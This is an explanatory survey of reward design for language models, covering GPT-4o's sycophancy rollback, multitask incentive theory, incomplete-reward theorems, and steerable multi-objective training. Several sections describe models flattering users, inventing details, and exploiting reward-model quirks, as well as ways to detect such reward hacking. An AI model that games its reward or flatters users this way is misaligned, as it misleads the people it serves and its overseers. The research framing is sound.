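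OpenAI can vouch for what it changed, what it tested and how the model behaved, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have played a part, and it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The account gives no reward weights and no results from retraining without the new signal. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

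Changes that pass tests separately can fail together. Suppose the main signal favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 0.3 points. One change favours the flattering reply by 0.2, and another favours it by 0.15. The candid reply still wins with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply wins by 0.05.

Results from the standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users looked good, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in the trial seemed to like it. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used, so the trial was a poor check on that reward.

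OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It called the launch the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

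Suppose a teacher spends $t_1$ hours on tested skills and $t_2$ on untested ones, and gets a bonus $\alpha$ for each hour's worth of tested results. The teacher chooses the hours that maximise

$$\alpha t_1+6(t_1+t_2)-\tfrac12t_1^2-\tfrac12t_2^2-\tfrac12t_1t_2$$

The second term is the satisfaction of teaching, so the teacher does some of both activities even without a bonus. The remaining terms subtract for effort, and the last one makes each activity more tiring the more time the teacher spends on the other. The solution is $t_1=4+\tfrac43\alpha$ and $t_2=4-\tfrac23\alpha$. The table assumes that an untested hour is worth three times as much to pupils as a tested one.

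| Bonus | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The largest bonus triples the test results and gets 50% more work out of the teacher, yet the pupils are worse off.

If the tests measure results without error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

$$\alpha=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

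Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an extra hour on tested and untested skills. $C_{22}$ is how fast the cost of an untested hour rises with more untested work, and $C_{12}$ is how fast it rises with more tested work. In the example, the best bonus is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, a penalty for good test results. If teachers could lower the scores at no cost to themselves, the best bonus would be zero. If the two activities did not compete, $C_{12}$ would be zero and the best bonus would be 1.

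Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if workers don't mind how they divide their hours between a measured duty and an unmeasured one, any bonus for the measured duty, however small, draws all their effort away from the other. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured duty, a fixed wage is best.

A policy does not get tired or earn a wage. Its closest equivalent to limited effort is a length limit or the KL penalty, and behaviour inherited from the reference model corresponds to the teacher's unpaid work.

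A reward for one objective can harm another if the two compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Accuracy and clarity look like complements in Lu and Jiang's experiments, where training for accuracy alone also made answers clearer. Brevity and coverage were substitutes in their four-token news summaries, even though both earned a reward.

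Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Training specialist models is similar, but it can't assign frankness and a correct dose to different models when the same reply needs both.

### When the reward omits something entirely

The teacher in the example can do no worse than abandon untested skills. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an incomplete reward can do unlimited damage. They make four main assumptions:

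- People value several features of the world, and more of any feature is better.
- The features share limited resources, so lowering one always frees something for the others.
- The reward increases with some of the features and ignores the rest.
- The machine keeps optimising until the reward is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded feature. That would increase the reward, so the process could not have converged.

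The second theorem covers the total loss in wellbeing, which eventually takes people below any given level if some omitted feature can fall far enough. This result holds exactly when moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition. Suppose two features share 2 units of a resource, each is worth the logarithm of what it receives, and the reward counts only the first.

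| Units left for the omitted feature | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | −1.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | −3.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | −6.22 |

The reward can never exceed 0.693, but the total value keeps falling as the reward creeps towards that limit.

The loss is milder in the paper's own example, a system that recommends content. The total value is the sum of four features, whose squares may add up to at most 100. If the two rewarded features start at 1 and the two omitted ones at 7, the total value starts at 16. It rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 as the omitted features reach zero. The loss stops there because, with squares, pushing a feature below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. The example therefore violates the second assumption, but it does show how optimisation can raise the total value before lowering it.

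Relaxing the assumptions changes the conclusion. If the machine can hold every omitted feature constant, a suitable reward rises only when people are better off, but the machine must then protect features nobody has listed. Letting people revise the reward at regular intervals is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the machine destroys a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine never wastes resources in this way, people can keep gaining by rewarding the features that matter most at the moment, provided they update the reward before conditions change much. Combining frequent updates with protection for the omitted features leads to the best possible outcome.

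Most language model training violates the fourth assumption because developers stop after a set number of updates and often add a KL penalty. An omitted quality may also have a lower limit. A reply's helpfulness can't fall below zero, for example, though the harm that follows from the reply may be much harder to bound.

### Applying the theory to language models

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already urged researchers to treat incomplete rewards as a fundamental problem and not only as poor engineering. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and claim to prove that some reward hacking is inevitable. In their model, a policy divides limited effort among qualities with true values $w_i$. It behaves as if the values were

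$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward measures quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the weight in the reward and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives behaviour. Unmeasured qualities lose the most relative to their true value, so they get too little effort.

The proof gives the direction of the distortion but not its size. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, each improves with the square root of effort, and the reward measures two of them at their true value. With $\lambda=0.5$, the unmeasured quality gets 11% of the effort instead of a third, but total quality is only about 4% below the best possible. With $\lambda=0.9$, the loss is about 14%. The paper also predicts that a measured quality gets too little effort if its reward weight is below its true value, but this fails in the example.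 If both reward weights drop to 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, each measured quality still gets 44% of the effort, more than the ideal third.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950, while evaluation budgets are unlikely to grow a hundredfold. One objection is that a single judge could read the whole record of a task and check all the interactions together. The better reply is that no judge notices everything, which their model already assumes. Wang and Huang instead reply that a single score carries only one dimension of information, but a single score equal to the true total value would cause no distortion. They also accept that an unmeasured quality suffers less if it improves along with a measured one, and they report no experiments.

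#### What small models learned to do

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained policies from two model families, Qwen and Llama, against reward models from the same families, all with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. They used two larger reward models, which were not involved in the training, to measure true quality. After 600 updates, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in measured quality, though measured quality levelled off and did not collapse.

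Neither of the small reward models could check facts. The researchers tested the trained policies on 300 factual questions and on 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Correct | No answer | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None | 35% | 21% | 95% |
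| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Correct answers became less common in all four cases, as the theory would predict, but in different ways. The Qwen reward model scored confident detail highly, so policies made things up. The Llama one scored apparent diligence highly, so policies explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Sycophancy hardly changed, although the reward models did not penalise it. Wang and colleagues think this is because neither gave agreement a higher score. A badly measured quality therefore need not decline if sacrificing it doesn't raise the reward.

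These are very small models, and the measure of true quality was itself a pair of reward models. Judges from another model family agreed with that measure on about 86% of comparisons.

### Whether extra rewards make exploitation harder

Adding scorers could make a reward harder to exploit, because a trick has to fool all of them, or easier, because each scorer adds a weakness. Much depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose a trick has a 20% chance of fooling each of three scorers, independently. If a response must satisfy all three, the trick works 0.8% of the time. If the scores are added, the trick raises the total whenever it fools at least one scorer, which happens 49% of the time.

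*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) adds penalties for known kinds of exploitation to a reward for correctness. These penalties can work only against tricks the designer has thought of. By contrast, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that sparse rewards, which score only the outcome, are harder to hack because they offer "fewer degrees of freedom".

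Wang and colleagues rewarded each response with the lower of two reward models' scores. Responses grew to 728 tokens, and outside judges preferred them to the starting model's responses in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% when training used one reward model. The two reward models came from different families but were trained on the same preference data. Both tended to overrate long responses, and taking the lower score does little to correct a bias that both models share.

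An extra scorer helped when it was better than the first. In another experiment, the larger reward models rescored a random sample of rollouts. Their score replaced the original, minus a penalty if the original had been much too high. When they rescored 20% of rollouts, judges preferred the result 71.4% of the time. Rescoring only 2%, with penalties ten times as large, gave 67.2%, hardly better than no rescoring. The rare large penalties produced extreme advantages, so a few rollouts dominated each update.

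A rubric may contain twenty criteria, but if the same model judges them all, a phrase that biases its judgment can raise the score on every one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness among the problems seen in rubric-based training, and introduces a test system that plants known biases in the judge to study how they trigger reward hacking.

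### A reward that spread beyond its setting

Rewards can also change behaviour where nobody applied them. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit came largely from a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI compared training responses to the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward scored the responses with those words higher. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

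The bias in the reward is well documented, but the spread to other settings is an inference from these parallel increases. OpenAI also describes a second route, in which developers reuse a model's responses as examples for later supervised training, so a habit rewarded in one setting can become part of the general training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, which is a sensible repair but doesn't show how much each route contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was known, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 although it never had the Nerdy personality.

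Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to find by searching for the word. If a reward made a model slightly more deferential, the deference could spread in the same way and would be much harder to detect.

### Checks that could reveal the problem

#### Measures kept out of training

The most direct check is a score that training never uses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) pauses training every 20 updates to score the policy's responses to unfamiliar prompts with two judges, the one that supplies the reward and a stronger one from another model family. A widening gap between their scores is the warning sign, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

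*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three strong judges and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Even if each judge independently accepted 90% of good answers, only 73% would pass all three. The panel also uses the same rubric as the training judge, so it can detect criteria that the training judge scores wrongly but not criteria that the rubric omits.

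Evaluators need more than ordinary test prompts to find qualities the reward leaves out. Wang and colleagues' ordinary test prompts rarely involved things that don't exist, and measured quality on them held steady even though some policies made up answers about nearly every nonexistent thing they were asked about. A useful test of GPT-4o would have included users who were wrong, angry or about to do something rash.

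A measure becomes much less useful for evaluating a model once it has served as a reward in training. When Wang and colleagues used their larger reward models to score some of the rollouts, they switched to a different set of judges for the final comparison.

#### Removing one reward at a time

Retraining without one reward shows what that reward contributes. Doing this for each of seven rewards takes seven extra training runs, and testing every pair takes another 21. Pairs matter because rewards that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined, as OpenAI suspects happened with its changes to GPT-4o.

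An easier method is to change the responses rather than the policy. Wang and colleagues stripped the formatting from finished responses and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the gain in reward that quality did not support when both the policy and the reward model were Qwen, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model. OpenAI's comparison of responses with and without goblins works similarly. Both methods require researchers to already suspect a particular habit, so they are better at tracing a known habit than at finding a new one.

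#### Limiting how far optimisation runs

Stopping earlier can avoid some of the damage, because the useful gains tend to come first. In one of the Qwen runs, the unsupported share of the reward gain was 7% after 50 updates and 39% after 600, and measured quality peaked at update 370. The reward was still rising at that point, so a developer would have needed the separate quality measure to know when to stop.

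A stronger KL penalty also limits how far the policy can drift. Measured quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak when $\beta$ was 0.001, and by at most 0.007 when it was 0.01 or 0.05. These were mostly single runs, and some runs with $\beta$ at 0.005 lost as much as 0.10, so the exact effect is uncertain. The penalty also restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. If a policy has to become more accurate and stay frank, a penalty weak enough to allow the gain in accuracy also leaves it free to become less frank.

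## Can the trade-off be set by the user or adapted to the situation?

A parent giving a child medicine may want the dose and the daily limit in one sentence, while a pharmacist checking the same label may want the spacing between doses and the reason for the limit. They could agree on how brief and how complete each answer is and still rank the answers differently. The weights on brevity and completeness therefore reflect a judgement about what matters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object in *Rewarded soups* that fixing the weights before training leaves this judgement to engineers and makes it less transparent.

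One solution is to train a separate policy for each balance of objectives a user might want. With weights in steps of 10%, this takes 11 policies for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to cover the whole range with far fewer training runs.

### Early ways of postponing the choice

Rame and colleagues train one policy per reward, all from the same starting model, and then average their parameters, much as other developers merge specialist models. After training, the user can choose how much each policy counts in the average.

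The method relies on the averaged model scoring at least the average of the specialists' scores. If one specialist scores 0.9 for brevity and the other 0.3, the halfway model should score at least 0.6. Rame and colleagues found that this held for summaries, image captions and several other tasks, but they note that it fails for networks trained from scratch. Compared with policies trained separately for each balance, the averaged models did slightly worse overall on news summaries and slightly better on Reddit summaries.

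In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) needed only one model. They scored each training response with every reward model, wrote the scores into the prompt, and trained the model to produce that response. A user can then request particular scores. To turn weights into scores, any objective with a weight of at least $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of objectives, is set to its maximum. An objective with a smaller weight $w$ is set a fraction $Nw$ of the way up its range. For two objectives scored from 0 to 10, weights of 80% and 20% become requests for 10 and 4. Yang and colleagues report using about 10% of the computing time of the usual multi-objective training.

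Directional preference alignment, also from 2024, represents the user's priorities as a direction in the space of rewards. According to *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026), it uses these directions to select training responses. Multi-objective decoding, another 2024 method, keeps one model per objective and mixes their predictions for each token, so generating each token requires running all the models.

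### Measuring a family of policies

A steerable model is in effect a family of policies, one for each setting. Researchers usually compare such families by the hypervolume of their outcomes, which depends on a chosen reference point. Suppose three settings give scores for accuracy and brevity of (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.8). With the reference point at (0, 0), the area they dominate divides into three strips:

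$$0.4\times0.8+0.3\times0.6+0.2\times0.3=0.56$$

A model that the user can't adjust and that always scores (0.8, 0.75) has a hypervolume of 0.60, which is higher than the steerable model's. If the reference point moves to (−1, −1), the steerable model leads by 3.26 to 3.15. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so a small lead in hypervolume may depend on the choice of reference point.

Karouzos and Aletras add two measures of control. Span is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average scores across all the settings, so if the averages run from 0.1 to 0.6, the span is 0.5. A reversal occurs when raising an objective's weight lowers its average score. A wide span is useful only if the extra settings are worth choosing, so span needs to be read together with hypervolume.

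### Newer steerable models

Karouzos and Aletras's own method, LambdaMix, freezes the original model and trains one adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each objective. The user's weights, $\lambda_t$, determine how strongly each adapter acts on a layer:

$$W(\lambda)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_t\lambda_tB_tA_t$$

$W_0$ contains the layer's original parameters, $B_tA_t$ is the adapter for objective $t$, and $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scale. During training, LambdaMix standardises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then weights the rewards by the same $\lambda$. Rewarded soups combine policies that were trained separately, whereas LambdaMix trains each mixture towards the balance of objectives it is meant to provide.

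The table shows the results when Karouzos and Aletras trained Qwen3.5-9B for helpfulness and harmlessness with one or both uses of $\lambda$ kept fixed.

| Varied during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapters only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

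Varying both was necessary for useful control. The hypervolumes differ much less than the spans, which again shows that hypervolume is a poor measure of how far a user can steer. Training LambdaMix required 32,000 generated responses, compared with 160,000 for five separate policies. LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on three Qwen models, but on Olmo 3 7B a method that routes between separately trained adapters did better.

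A model trained with the weights written in its prompt had spans of only 0.30 and 0.38 in the same experiment. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports much better results from prompts with a method called MAESTRO. It begins each prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and rewards the response using those weights. After each batch, it shifts training towards the weights for which the policy earns the lowest weighted reward.

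The table gives the training time for a 7-billion-parameter model with two objectives.

| Method | How the user changes the balance | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| One policy per balance | Choose one of 11 policies | 101.9 |
| Rewarded soups | Average two policies | 18.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Request scores in the prompt | 20.1 |
| MAESTRO | State weights in the prompt | 9.0 |

Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded the separately trained policies. They also rescored the finished responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO kept its lead, but Rewards-in-Context scored far worse, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of the reward models it was trained with.

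The two studies used different base models and training algorithms, and neither compared LambdaMix with MAESTRO. Prompting seems to need training to work well, since Lee and colleagues found that the untrained model's responses covered only a fifth to a quarter of the range. *MATO* (2026) also reports limited steering from prompts alone. Its method combines predictions according to the user's target weights and adjusts the weights as the response develops. This gave better control than the other training-free methods.

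MAESTRO chooses the training weights where the policy earns the lowest reward, which can direct training to settings where the policy cannot improve. Suppose the policy earns 0.6 at one setting where 0.9 is possible, and 0.5 at another where 0.5 is the maximum. MAESTRO would choose the second, although only the first has room to improve.

#### Objectives that a program can and cannot check

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, trained a model for both mathematical accuracy, which a program can check, and engaging explanations, which a judge must assess. The model has a shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Users choose weights that set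 how much each head contributes to the next token.

Shen and colleagues also tried guided decoding. The policy generates several candidates for the next step in its answer, and a process reward model, which scores partial answers, picks one.

| Method, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1% | 0.50 |
| Two models averaged | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Accuracy head | 73.5% | 0.87 |
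| Engagement head | 72.7% | 0.88 |
| Both heads, guided for accuracy | 80.0% | 0.86 |
| Both heads, guided for engagement | 72.1% | 0.91 |

The two heads behave almost alike, so most of the benefit comes from training them together, and choosing between them gives the user little control. Guided decoding gives more control, but in a speed test with five candidates per step it took about four times as long as choosing at random. The accuracy gain is more convincing than the engagement gain, because Shen and colleagues used a language model to judge engagement both when they prepared the training data and when they tested the result.

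Separate heads helped more when preferences conflicted. On examples where the more helpful answer was the less honest one, ordinary DPO on the pooled preferences lowered the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. The model with separate heads scored about 0.61 for helpfulness and 0.35 for honesty when both heads contributed equally. In tutoring dialogues, however, guiding an untrained model towards accuracy still lowered its engagement score from 0.34 to 0.27.

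### What the surveys propose

In their conclusion, Ji and colleagues call for a move from "static rule-following to dynamic value co-creation". They list research directions but don't describe a working system or test for any of them.

#### Distributions over preferences

The first proposal is to represent a range of preferences instead of one score. If 60% of comparisons favour the short answer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it the same score advantage whether 60% of people firmly prefer short answers or everyone is nearly indifferent. Telling these cases apart requires recording who made each choice and asking the same people more than once.

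MAESTRO is the closest working system to this, since it trains on a distribution of weights. But it picks that distribution to be difficult for the policy, so the distribution doesn't represent what any group of people wants. Combining several reward models, another approach that Ji and colleagues discuss, mainly measures how uncertain those models are. Even a distribution that accurately represented what people want would not determine which answer to give when they disagree.

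A system could instead infer the balance from the situation. Zhong and colleagues mention a reward model with an added layer that selects suitable objectives for each task, and Karouzos and Aletras mention a method that infers preferences from the prompt. Either method could help with the parent and the pharmacist if the wording of the question shows which of them is asking.

#### Rewards updated from live interaction

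Ji and colleagues also suggest that rewards could adapt to users' votes, comments and corrections as their expectations change. This would require separating lasting preferences from passing reactions and guarding against people who try to manipulate the feedback. Karouzos and Aletras describe a more limited system, UserAlign, which asks a user to compare responses and uses the answers to select a response from a pool. An error there affects only the response selected for that user, whereas an error in a shared reward can change the model for everyone. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o shows this risk.

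#### Learning to form rewards

In meta-reward learning, a model would train on many tasks with known rewards to learn how to construct a suitable reward for an unfamiliar task from a description or a few examples. Ji and colleagues' survey describes work by Frans and colleagues that comes close. It uses data samples to encode an unknown reward function as a vector, which then guides reinforcement learning on various tasks. Among language models, the CARE-RL judge does part of this by writing a rubric for each suitable prompt.

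MAESTRO offers indirect evidence that such skills can transfer. After Lee and colleagues trained it on one pair of objectives, it could steer between a different pair when they changed only the instruction. This shows that a policy can follow new priorities, but it doesn't show that a model can devise a sound reward.

The main difficulty is that many different rewards can fit the same few examples. If a user prefers the one-sentence dosing answer to the 150-word one, the reason could be that it is shorter or that it leaves out advice about ringing a doctor. A model that guesses wrong would then train on its own mistake, and for an unfamiliar task there may be no independent check to reveal it.

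#### Institutions and several stakeholders

A hospital might forbid dosing advice for infants, parents might want quick answers, and a regulator might require a warning. Ji and colleagues want rewards to balance such interests fairly and to include governance rules. The rules must be precise enough to check, and there must be a procedure for resolving conflicts between them.

Meta's mixture of judges comes closest to providing the first part, but its tests did not involve institutions negotiating what the rules should be. Fair representation of stakeholders in a reward has therefore mostly not been achieved, and the difficulty is as much political as technical.

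#### Rewards grounded in physical experience

For robots, Ji and colleagues propose rewards that account for space, time and safety. A general reward model would have to use cameras and other sensors to judge the progress of different robots on many tasks. Zhong and colleagues cite studies of reward models for robotic manipulation, including a 2023 study by Chu and colleagues that uses feedback from a language model to speed up learning. Neither survey describes a reward model that works across many robots and tasks.

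However, a scorer may lack the evidence it needs. A video can show a robot's fingers around a glass but not how hard they are squeezing. Training in simulation avoids breaking real glasses, but Zhong and colleagues describe the gap between simulated and real environments as an unsolved problem.

#### Rules, long tasks and shared values

Zhong and colleagues also recommend combining rules with learned rewards, which they say is already a growing trend. Their other main direction, rewards for agents that carry out long tasks, is less settled because success may become clear only after many steps. Shen and colleagues' process reward model addresses this by adding $\gamma^{n-t}$ to a step's reward if the final answer is correct, where $n-t$ is the number of steps remaining and $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, success five steps later adds 0.59, but success 50 steps later adds only 0.005.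 Raising $\gamma$ preserves more of the reward for early steps, but also gives more credit to steps that contributed nothing.

Ji and colleagues' most ambitious idea is that models should help people form their values by raising dilemmas and offering other perspectives. But a model that helped users clarify their views could produce the same change in stated preferences as one that talked them into its own, and the survey offers no measure to tell the two apart.

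### Who should choose

The case for user control is strongest when a choice affects mainly the user, such as whether a pharmacist gets long answers or a parent gets short ones. Shen and colleagues add that adjustable objectives can suit communities with different norms and make the trade-offs clearer. But a user can adjust only what the rewards measure, so somebody who wants frankness can't get it from settings for brevity and safety. Rame and colleagues guarantee that some average of the models will suit a user if the user's preferences are a weighted sum of the training rewards.

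Harmlessness is different because a dangerous answer can hurt other people. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that users could lower its weight, and recommend testing the settings before release and restricting them where necessary. A minimum weight may not be enough. When they asked LambdaMix about manipulation techniques in marketing, the response's harmlessness score was 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness. Requiring at least half the weight on harmlessness would have allowed the most harmful of these three responses. A limit on the harm in each response addresses the risk more directly and still lets users adjust the balance within that limit.

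Developers may also need to limit settings that would surprise the user, since few people who ask for a particular format would expect most of the answers to be wrong. In another LambdaMix experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model had to solve math problems while following formatting instructions. With all the weight on the instructions, it followed 98% of them but solved only 47% of the problems. With all the weight on accuracy, it solved 95% of the problems and followed 75% of the instructions.

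#### When people need a common answer

Separate settings for each user avoid many disagreements, but some choices have to be shared, such as the default balance or the limit on harm. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always meet four conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking for any set of individual rankings.
- It ranks one option above another if everybody does.
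- It ranks two options using only people's preferences between those two.
- It does not let one person decide every ranking.

Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three answers the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

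Arrow's theorem still allows some shared decisions. If users differ only over answer length, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal, no other length beats the median ideal in a majority vote. Rules that use the strength of people's preferences can also avoid the theorem's impossibility result, but they need scores that mean the same thing for different people.

Even if users' scores can be compared, somebody has to choose a rule for weighing them. Suppose one default gives nine users a satisfaction of 0.9 and a tenth user 0.1, while another gives all ten 0.7. The first has the higher average, 0.82, but the second is better for the worst-off user. More preference data could make these figures more accurate, but it would not determine whether the average or the worst-off user should matter more.
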